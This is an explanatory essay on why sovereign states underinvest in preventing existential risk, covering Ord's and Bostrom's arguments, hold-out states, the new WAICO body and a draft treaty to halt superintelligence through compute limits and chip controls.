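# Global institutions for existential risk and the problem of hold-out states

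## Why sovereign states underinvest in preventing existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The most often cited are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, all of which could cause harm across borders. There is no world government to deal with them, only some two hundred sovereign states and the treaties and international organisations they have chosen to join. Philosophers, economists and international relations scholars disagree about whether this arrangement can keep the danger low, and about what to do when one country refuses to help and the others cannot succeed without it.

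### What makes a catastrophe existential

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) follows Nick Bostrom in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The Precipice* describes losing this potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Extinction is the obvious case, but Ord adds two in which people survive: a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never rebuild, and a worldwide totalitarian regime whose surveillance and indoctrination make it impossible to overthrow.

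Humanity can recover from a global catastrophe that is not existential, however many people it kills. The Black Death killed between 20 and 50 per cent of Europe's population, by Ord's figures, and European civilisation carried on. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a bigger difference between the first two, but he held that the difference between the second and third is very much greater, because the earth will stay habitable for another billion years and only the third outcome leaves nobody to live in that time. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which Finland's foreign ministry funded, repeats the example but cautions that Parfit seems to assume the surviving 1 per cent would recover, which may not be a safe assumption.

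Whether a nuclear war would threaten human survival depends partly on its scale. The Global Priorities Project cites a model in which an exchange of 4,000 nuclear weapons would cool the planet by around 8°C and make it impossible to grow food for four to five years. A regional war with 100 weapons might put two billion people at risk of starvation but would be unlikely to cause human extinction. Both estimates are very uncertain.

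No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so every treaty, refusal and late response that anyone can study concerns either a smaller harm or a disaster that has so far not occurred. Arguments about institutions for preventing human extinction therefore rely on analogies with cases such as the ozone layer and bird flu, and these analogies may fail.

Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk by the value it would destroy ties it to one group's idea of a valuable future. Ord had already made an argument that roughly answers this objection, which is that concern for the present, duties to the past and hopes for the future all lead to the same priority. His argument works better for extinction than for the "bad set of futures", because governments that all want to avoid extinction may still disagree about which surviving world would count as ruined, and a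 global institution would have to act for all of them.

### Ord's three-part claim

In the second chapter of *The Precipice* Ord asks why the world neglects these risks, and part of his answer is a claim about institutions. It has three parts:

- Existential risks are best managed at the global level.
- The world lacks effective global institutions for the task, and this slows its reaction.
- The same lack makes it likelier that countries which refuse to take part will derail the whole effort.

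Ord spends only a few sentences on this and gives no historical example there of either the slowness or the derailing. Some of the three parts could also be true without the others. Global management might be best in principle, while a handful of capable states react faster in practice than any world body would. A refusal can derail an effort only if the effort needs the country that refuses. The Global Priorities Project observes that a single powerful actor might divert an asteroid, whereas avoiding nuclear war requires most or all nations to cooperate.

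The first part does come with an argument, and the argument is an economic one.

### The public good problem

Protection from existential risk is a global public good. It reaches every country, whether or not that country helped to pay for it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Markets supply too little of public goods such as clean air, so governments usually make everyone pay for them through taxes, but no authority can tax the whole world to pay for global public goods.

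Suppose a preventive measure costs 10 and is worth 100 to the world as a whole. A country that receives 5 per cent of the benefit gains 5. If it pays for the measure alone, it ends up 5 worse off, so it declines, and the world forgoes a net gain of 90. Twenty such countries could share the cost at 0.5 each, and each would have a net gain of 4.5. But each would gain the full 5 if the other nineteen paid.

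Ord uses population to estimate each country's share of the benefit from prevention. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's people, so even a well-informed British government that cared about its citizens' long-term interests would value prevention at about a hundredth of its true worth. The fraction is a fiftieth for Russia, a twentieth for the United States and a fifth for China. Population is a rough measure, and the American share would be much larger if benefit were measured by what citizens could afford to pay for their own safety.

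The public good argument shows that states will stop investing in prevention too early, not that they will do nothing. A government acts alone whenever its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, and with human survival at stake the benefit may be enormous. In the example above, a country with China's share would gain 20 and would sensibly pay the 10 by itself. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind to argue for prevention. The economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh explains the shortfall in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), where he says that the marginal social benefit of prevention exceeds the marginal private benefit. A country buys safety until the next unit costs more than it is worth to that country,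 even though further units would still be well worth their price to everyone together.

The same arithmetic applies when states create danger. If a British policy raises the risk of extinction, Britons bear about 1 per cent of the expected harm, as Ord points out, but may receive all of the benefit. In the Australian Treasury lecture's model, the probability of extinction rises with dangerous capability and falls with defensive capacity. Firms and governments have strong reasons to increase dangerous capability, which brings profits or strategic advantage, but weaker reasons to strengthen defence, because much of the benefit spills over to rivals.

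States spend little on preventing existential risk. Ord reported in 2020 that the body responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than it costs to run an average McDonald's restaurant. Tens of millions of dollars went into reducing existential risk from AI, compared with billions for making AI more capable. These figures fit the public good argument, but they fit other explanations equally well. A government that does not believe in a danger will not pay to prevent it, even if it has no opportunity to free ride. Ord thinks people are indifferent more because they do not believe in the risk than because they have concluded that extinction would not matter.

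Psychology may add to the neglect. The Global Priorities Project cites a 1992 study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. If officials are as insensitive to scale as the people in that study, a world body staffed by them would be too. Global institutions remedy divided costs and benefits, but it is not obvious that they remedy any of the other causes on this list.

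### Why nobody can simply send the bill

A government can tax people who would rather not pay, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A state usually becomes a party, with duties under the treaty, only after its government has signed the treaty and then ratified it under its own constitution. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their nuclear weapons don't violate it. Many treaties also let a party leave after giving notice. The UN Security Council can issue orders to all UN members, but they accepted that power when they joined, and any of the five permanent members can veto its use.

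The need for states' consent makes a public good difficult to supply, but not impossible. The forum essay *What if states don't listen?* concludes from this need that many strategies against existential risk are "completely unworkable without some restriction of state sovereignty", which is too strong as a general rule. The Montreal Protocol, which limits the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came into force in 1989 with no central body to enforce it. The Global Priorities Project reports that nearly every state ratified it and that scientists expected the ozone layer to recover fully by the middle of this century, but adds that many existential risks may be much harder to resolve.

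### The people who are not yet born

Ord thinks that even if all the world's governments agreed to share the cost of prevention, they would still spend too little, because most of the people who would benefit belong to later generations. Future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, as the Australian Treasury lecture puts it, and they cannot compensate anyone now alive for protecting them. Governments that neglect prevention save money now and leave the risk to their successors.

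Standard economic discounting can make this underinvestment worse. Economists often discount future income by 3 to 5 per cent a year. Leigh notes that at 5 per cent, one human life today would outweigh eight billion lives five hundred years from now, a conclusion few people would accept.

Future generations' lack of a political voice may explain less of the neglect than one would think. Leigh reports estimates by the economist Charles Jones of what a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. Some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1 per cent of GDP every year even if the unborn count for nothing, and in his baseline selfish version the figure is above 8 per cent. The results depend heavily on assumptions about the size of the risk and how far money can reduce it. But if they are anywhere near right, people now alive are failing to protect themselves, which future generations'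 lack of a voice cannot explain. Jones's estimates also leave open which country should pay.

### Free riders, hold-outs and secret violators

Countries can fail to cooperate in three ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because the remedies differ.

A free rider benefits from safety that others provide without contributing to it. Climate policy is a familiar example. *Global Climate Change Effort Looks for Reboot After Stalling* (Worland, 2018) reported that several key countries were failing to meet their own commitments to cut emissions. Those countries would still share in whatever the others achieved. But a state that lacks the means to contribute is not free riding in any useful sense. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported that almost half of all states had yet to comply fully with the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries prepare for and report outbreaks,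 even after the longest extensions allowed. Some lacked the resources. Poorer countries also complained that rich ones pressed for the parts of the rules that protected rich countries and ignored the rest.

A hold-out state openly refuses to join, ratify or stay in an agreement whose success depends on it. Between July 2005 and December 2007 Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, more than any other country, and 81 per cent of the patients died. Its government barred scientists from sharing samples with international laboratories, which *What if states don't listen?* treats as a danger to the whole region. Indonesia was refusing to take part in an established practice of sharing viruses rather than rejecting a treaty. But the case shows the distinguishing feature of a hold-out, because other countries could not make up for the missing samples by paying more.

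Suppose the measure in the earlier example works only if all twenty countries take part. A single refusal then destroys the entire benefit, including the refusing country's own net gain of 4.5. Refusing therefore makes sense only if taking part would cost that country more than it gains, or if it hopes to get something for its consent. It has strong bargaining power because the other nineteen stand to lose a total of 85.5. Indonesia, which did want something in return, complained that foreign companies were turning its samples into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

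A secret violator joins an agreement and covertly breaks it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built a vast biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. The other parties had given up their own weapons, believing they were getting something in return. A better bargain might have brought in Indonesia, but it would not have stopped the Soviet programme. That required verification, a way for states to check that others keep an agreement, and the convention had no inspectors.

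### Four views of what to do

Ord and others would give the task of preventing existential risk to global institutions with real authority, and Ord sketches what such an institution would need. Others think willing countries should begin without the reluctant ones and make membership attractive enough to draw them in later. Advocates of national strength and deterrence reply that powerful states have enough at stake to pay for much of the prevention themselves, and that they can restrain dangerous rivals better than a treaty can. Still others object that an authority strong enough to compel every state could become a permanent worldwide tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

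## The case for institutions with global authority

The public good argument implies that states will spend too little on prevention, but not that anyone needs the power to compel them, since a treaty or a few rich countries might make up the difference. Bostrom goes further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argues that some inventions could ruin any civilisation that polices its citizens and coordinates its states as loosely as ours does, and that only much stronger policing and much stronger global governance would give general protection.

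### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning mildly harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than careful policy, and it cannot uninvent a technology once it has been invented.

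Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not then have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If a government had closed its physics departments, scientists abroad would still have made the same discovery, and people would have hidden some glass and batteries from any attempt to confiscate them. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

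The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
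- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is conditional on technology continuing to advance and the world staying semi-anarchic, so it is not a prediction of doom. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

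Bostrom also defines "devastation" to include outcomes well short of extinction. The death of 15 per cent of the world's population would count, and so would a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasted over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, but humanity could probably recover from a 15 per cent loss. The hypothesis bears directly on existential risk only in a stronger version, which he states separately, in which the black ball causes an existential catastrophe.

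### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts black balls by who would do the damage and why.

Bostrom uses the easy atomic bomb as his example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology becomes so destructive and so easy to use that the people who cannot be deterred, the "apocalyptic residual", are enough to devastate civilisation. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The weapon need not be very easy to make if each use does enough harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could produce a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

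In a Type-2a vulnerability the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. During the Cold War each superpower kept missiles on submarines, and strategists widely believed that neither side could destroy the other's submarine fleet in a first strike and so be sure of escaping retaliation. Bostrom notes that this belief may have been wrong, because a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. He imagines a world in which both sides could easily track such submarines and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived relatively unscathed, and fear of the other's strike could have driven both towards war. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, might be a real case of this type. The leading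 developer might have to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival.

Type-2b vulnerabilities involve many actors who each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so the same emissions warm it by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. Each driver and factory there would have a reason to keep emitting, though none could devastate civilisation alone.

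A Type-0 vulnerability is a disaster that nobody foresees. A physics experiment might start a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Better coordination would not by itself prevent a Type-0 disaster, because even perfectly coordinated governments would go ahead if they did not foresee the danger.

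Bostrom's four examples are counterfactual or speculative. They make each type intelligible, but they give no idea how many black balls the urn contains.

### From vulnerability to authority

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, or strengthen preventive policing or global governance. He rejects a general halt to invention because it would be hardly realistic and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

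Changing people's motives would reduce the risk only modestly. If a new weapon let an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks the number each user could kill is about as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of willing killers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain across several powers of ten. Halving the number of such people would avert disaster only if the number needed lay between the new total and the old one, a range of just 0.3 powers of ten (the logarithm of 2). If the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, halving reduces the risk by 5 to 10 per cent, which matches Bostrom's own estimate.

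That leaves policing and governance. To protect against a Type-1 vulnerability, a state would have to stop practically every attempt to exploit it. Bostrom describes a system that might do this, in which everyone wears a device around the neck that uploads video and sound. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the flagged recordings and send police or a drone. Bostrom deliberately gives the device an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag".

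Each country does its own policing, but one lax country could undo the efforts of all the others. If a single malicious release could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without the necessary surveillance, including a well-governed state that refused because its constitution protects privacy. That state would be a hold-out in the full sense, because every other country's safety would depend on its consent. Ord asserts that refusals can derail the whole effort, and Bostrom's pandemic case shows clearly how that could happen. The case depends on there being a pathogen that nobody is known to have made, and no adequate defence against it.

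Better policing does little to prevent a first strike, because the states themselves are the danger. Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations effectively. To prevent a first strike, he wants an authority that can order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and can inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. Extreme global warming would also call for an authority that could compel every state to cut emissions. It would not require constant surveillance of individuals, because dangerous concentrations of greenhouse gases take years to build up and it would not matter much if a few polluters escaped.

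Bostrom uses "strong" global governance to mean the capacity to solve the gravest coordination problems reliably, even when states have powerful reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it. An institution with that capacity would, almost by definition, prevent the war in the first-strike case. He says little about whether states could build such an institution or would submit to it.

Bostrom's argument does not favour a world organisation in particular. He accepts that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, a single superpower would in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency. Someone who prefers a representative body to a hegemon needs further reasons, such as legitimacy. Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true. He leaves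 open whether that reason outweighs the drawbacks, which include the danger of a global tyranny.

### Inventions that protect

One objection is that people also invent protections, such as vaccines, air filters and missile defences. If a cheap remedy soon followed every dangerous invention, the world might get through its vulnerable periods without anyone to compel states.

Bostrom anticipates this and allows that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes reasonably affordable or when the dangerous technology is lost. He also recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks and methods for detecting secret weapons programmes. He admits that this policy makes no sense in the original urn model, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so he amends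 the model to give the balls textures that hint at their colours.

He replies that protective inventions can buy time but do not solve the problem in general. Some weapons may be much easier to build than to defend against, possibly even once technology has advanced as far as it can go. He thinks nuclear weapons may be an example.

This shows that permanent vulnerabilities are possible, but not that they are common. If defences usually arrive in time, the case for a permanent global authority applies only to the exceptions. But protective technology is itself largely a public good, so defences may arrive late unless somebody pays for them on the world's behalf.

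### Why Bostrom would not wait

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to act if they waited until a black ball came into view. An agreement takes time to explain, negotiate and set up. Hold-outs and domestic opposition can delay it for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

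There could be very little time to create the institution. If governments cannot explain the danger without telling people how to cause it, the institution would have to exist before the invention did.

The Cold War is one example, and Bostrom acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion. His practical advice is also more modest than his theory. He suggests that reformers might start where black balls seem most likely, for instance by tracking key biological materials and equipment and raising biosecurity standards worldwide. He adds that such measures would cover only some of the possible cases, and perhaps only temporarily.

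### What Ord asks of an institution

Bostrom describes what a global authority would have to achieve but says little about its design. Ord (2022) discusses that design in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, a short contribution to the United Nations' Human Development Report for 2021/22. In the text reprinted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, he writes that humanity has survived natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for 3,000 centuries, but that the risks we create ourselves appear much more probable and are still rising. He calls for an institution with foresight, trust, the ability to coordinate, and lasting buy-in from its members.

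Foresight, trust, coordination and lasting support each address a difficulty in Bostrom's argument. An institution needs foresight because learning from an existential catastrophe would come too late. It needs trust because governments will not otherwise give it secrets or act on its warnings about events that have never happened. Those warnings achieve nothing unless someone can coordinate the response. Support has to survive changes of government because new inventions can bring new dangers at any time.

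The requirements are hard to meet together. States more readily trust a body that cannot give them orders, but such a body may be unable to coordinate them in a crisis. Rules that make leaving difficult would help retain members, but would also make cautious governments slower to join.

### What existing bodies can and cannot do

No existing body has both general responsibility for existential risk and the power to compel states. Separate arrangements cover different dangers, and each lacks powers that Bostrom's argument would require.

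| Danger | Main arrangement | What it may do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspect nuclear material in states that have accepted inspection, and report violations to the UN Security Council | Bind states outside the treaty, or punish a violator itself |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | Hold meetings to review the treaty; members may complain to the Security Council | Send inspectors, because it has none |
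| Disease outbreaks | International Health Regulations and the World Health Organization | Declare an international emergency and recommend measures | Force a country to share samples or admit investigators |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | Require members to submit targets and report on them | Set a country's target or penalise it for missing one |

AI has no comparable worldwide treaty. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly settled the terms for two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the science and could supply some of the foresight that Ord wants. The dialogue, which held its first session in July 2026, gives governments a place to discuss policy. Neither body can order a government or a company to do anything. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, concludes that these initiatives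 cannot produce binding rules, and he reports that the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

China has gone further in setting up an organisation. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, though one of WAICO's declared priorities is to support the UN's work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch. He said "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

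By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, as Клерк.ру reported in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. Клерк.ру reports that it entered into force on 26 November too, but does not name a third country that has ratified it.

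WAICO's voting rule would make it hard for one reluctant member to stop the rest. Its Council, made up of the members, first seeks consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founders joined, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of them could carry a decision.

According to Magliveras, WAICO's functions are to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, build up members' capacities, coordinate strategies and technical standards, encourage joint research, promote global governance and cooperate with other organisations. None of these would allow it to inspect an AI developer or penalise a member. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce legally binding principles, but that would depend on how states use it. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the international law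 blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that governance is lagging dangerously behind the technology. It proposes a WAICO with the authority to harmonise safety standards and to monitor, which is closer to what Bostrom has in mind.

The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes military uses such as the swarms of killer drones that Bostrom lists among possible future versions of the first-strike problem. WAICO might still cover companies racing to build superintelligence, because most of their work is civilian. But the United States, where many of the leading companies are based, rejects global governance of AI. Neither it nor any European Union country is among the 37 members listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

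WAICO may therefore find it harder to gain trust than to gain members. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but notes that most have limited technological capabilities and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese standards. Buy-in is also weak, because any member may withdraw on one year's notice. A government that lost a vote on safety rules could leave the following year.

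## The case for a coalition that starts without every country

WAICO has dozens of members, but the United States is not one of them. Supporters of a coalition would instead start with the few states that matter most for a particular danger. Those states would make an agreement among themselves without needing the consent of reluctant governments, then persuade the others to join or stop them from doing harm.

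The fullest proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they argue that even that risk justifies stopping. They published the proposal again in July 2026, in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

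### Why begin with two countries

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A pause by one country therefore achieves little, and a pause by both gains some time but cannot last unless they also deal with everyone else.

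These rough estimates from late 2025 rest on one benchmarking firm's comparison of models from different countries. Catching up here means reaching the level at which the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence. A developer that had been following the leaders would also have nobody to copy beyond that point, so the pause might provide more time than the estimates suggest.

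Supporters of a coalition share Bostrom's worry about a single lax country. But unlike a plan for universal membership, a coalition can start work once two governments agree, while the rest decide whether to join.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow the United States and China because of their influence. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the coalition could impose economic sanctions on states that refused to join. Influence alone is weak support for such a confident forecast, but the coalition would also have leverage through the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A country that wanted to train large models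 outside the coalition would have to smuggle chips or build its own chip industry.

The founders do not control all of this. If the Dutch government refused to cooperate, it would harm the coalition more than most larger countries could. Taiwan presents a harder problem, because China does not recognize it as a state and would hardly welcome it as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

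### What members would give up

The draft limits the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit on further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the upper limit below what leading developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computing used in training instead. They describe their figures as best guesses.

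A limit on computing is only enforceable if governments know where the chips are. Members would therefore have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site, open to inspection, or declare the site where it already stands. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The number fits the training limits. Sixteen chips working at half their theoretical speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters are much faster, as Scher and colleagues calculate, and they want governments to find those first:

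| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments should have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Most AI chips sit in relatively few large data centres, so starting with the largest would bring the majority under supervision quickly. The treaty text gives each member 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but the timetable allows two years for the smallest.

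Under the draft, members would also restrict research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training it outside monitored sites, and building better AI chips. A technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to supervise. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research, but work on particular applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues compare these restrictions with the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

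An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus and appoint the head of the technical body. Only Council members would pay its regular budget. This would deal with part of the public good problem, because other members could not free ride on the cost of inspection if they were never asked to share it. But every member would still have to give up more powerful AI.

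### What happens to states that stay outside

Article I of the draft commits members not to build superintelligence. It also requires them to assist, or at least not impede, other members' reasonable measures to prevent non-members from building it. A member could decline to join sanctions against an outsider but could not obstruct them.

This goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise only not to help other states acquire the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea left it, and all four obtained nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think the world cannot risk even one such failure with superintelligence.

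Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. To put this into practice, Article VI would normally bar members from selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members. Members would also need approval to sell non-members any other "advanced" chip, which the draft defines broadly enough to include modern phone processors. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but they would need the Council's consent to sell each other chip-making equipment, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

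An outsider could still rent computing power in a member's data centre, where inspectors would be watching. Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could also cut off that access and stop outsiders from using AI models over the internet.

Article X encourages members to look for dangerous AI work in non-member countries but does not oblige them to. It also lets the Council ask non-members for information and requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Members would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request, but non-members would not, because they have not agreed to do so.

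Article XII sets out what members may do if there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they must begin with measures such as trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage computers remotely, seize chips or bomb the hardware. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and may not be used to conquer territory or change a government. A state that uses force must publicly explain its target and say what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

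The conditions for using force are looser than they first appear, because any member may act on its own judgment and the Council reviews the action rather than authorising it. Article II also presumes that unauthorised AI development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. The coalition would therefore have grounds to act against a non-member that trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, though bombing would still have to be a last resort.

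Scher and colleagues justify this by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a non-member under attack could hit back and its allies could help it. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They acknowledge that a precedent shows that a measure is feasible, not that it is effective.

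Leaving would not help a reluctant state much. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, as WAICO does, but during that time the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Afterwards it remains subject to Article XII. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

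The draft is designed to take away a hold-out's usual bargaining power. A government that refused to sign would face almost the same prohibition as a member and get none of the benefits. The plan works only if the coalition can detect and stop a determined outsider.

### Certification and access to markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a gentler kind of coalition. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. It would not certify companies, which would still deal with their own national regulators. The proposal is modeled on the UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

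Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The organisation could later make these bans a condition of certification. Sanctions usually suffer from a free-rider problem, because each country would like the others to bear the cost of lost trade. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with an outsider would risk losing its certificate, and with it access to every certified market.

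Whether a country joins can depend on how many countries found the coalition. Suppose lax rules are worth 4 to a country, and selling to each certified country is worth 1. If there are three certified countries, a country that stays out loses sales worth 3, so it keeps its lax rules. If there are five, it would lose sales worth 5, so it joins, and the next country then has more to lose by staying out. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players might be enough to begin with. They add that a small founding group may help bring about a broad agreement, since the other countries would know that it could go ahead without them.

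They also consider countries that want to comply but lack the means. The organisation could monitor companies for governments that have no capable regulator, and it or a separate body would share safe AI technology. Scher and colleagues similarly offer members chips and infrastructure, but one condition is that members give up developing more powerful general AI altogether.

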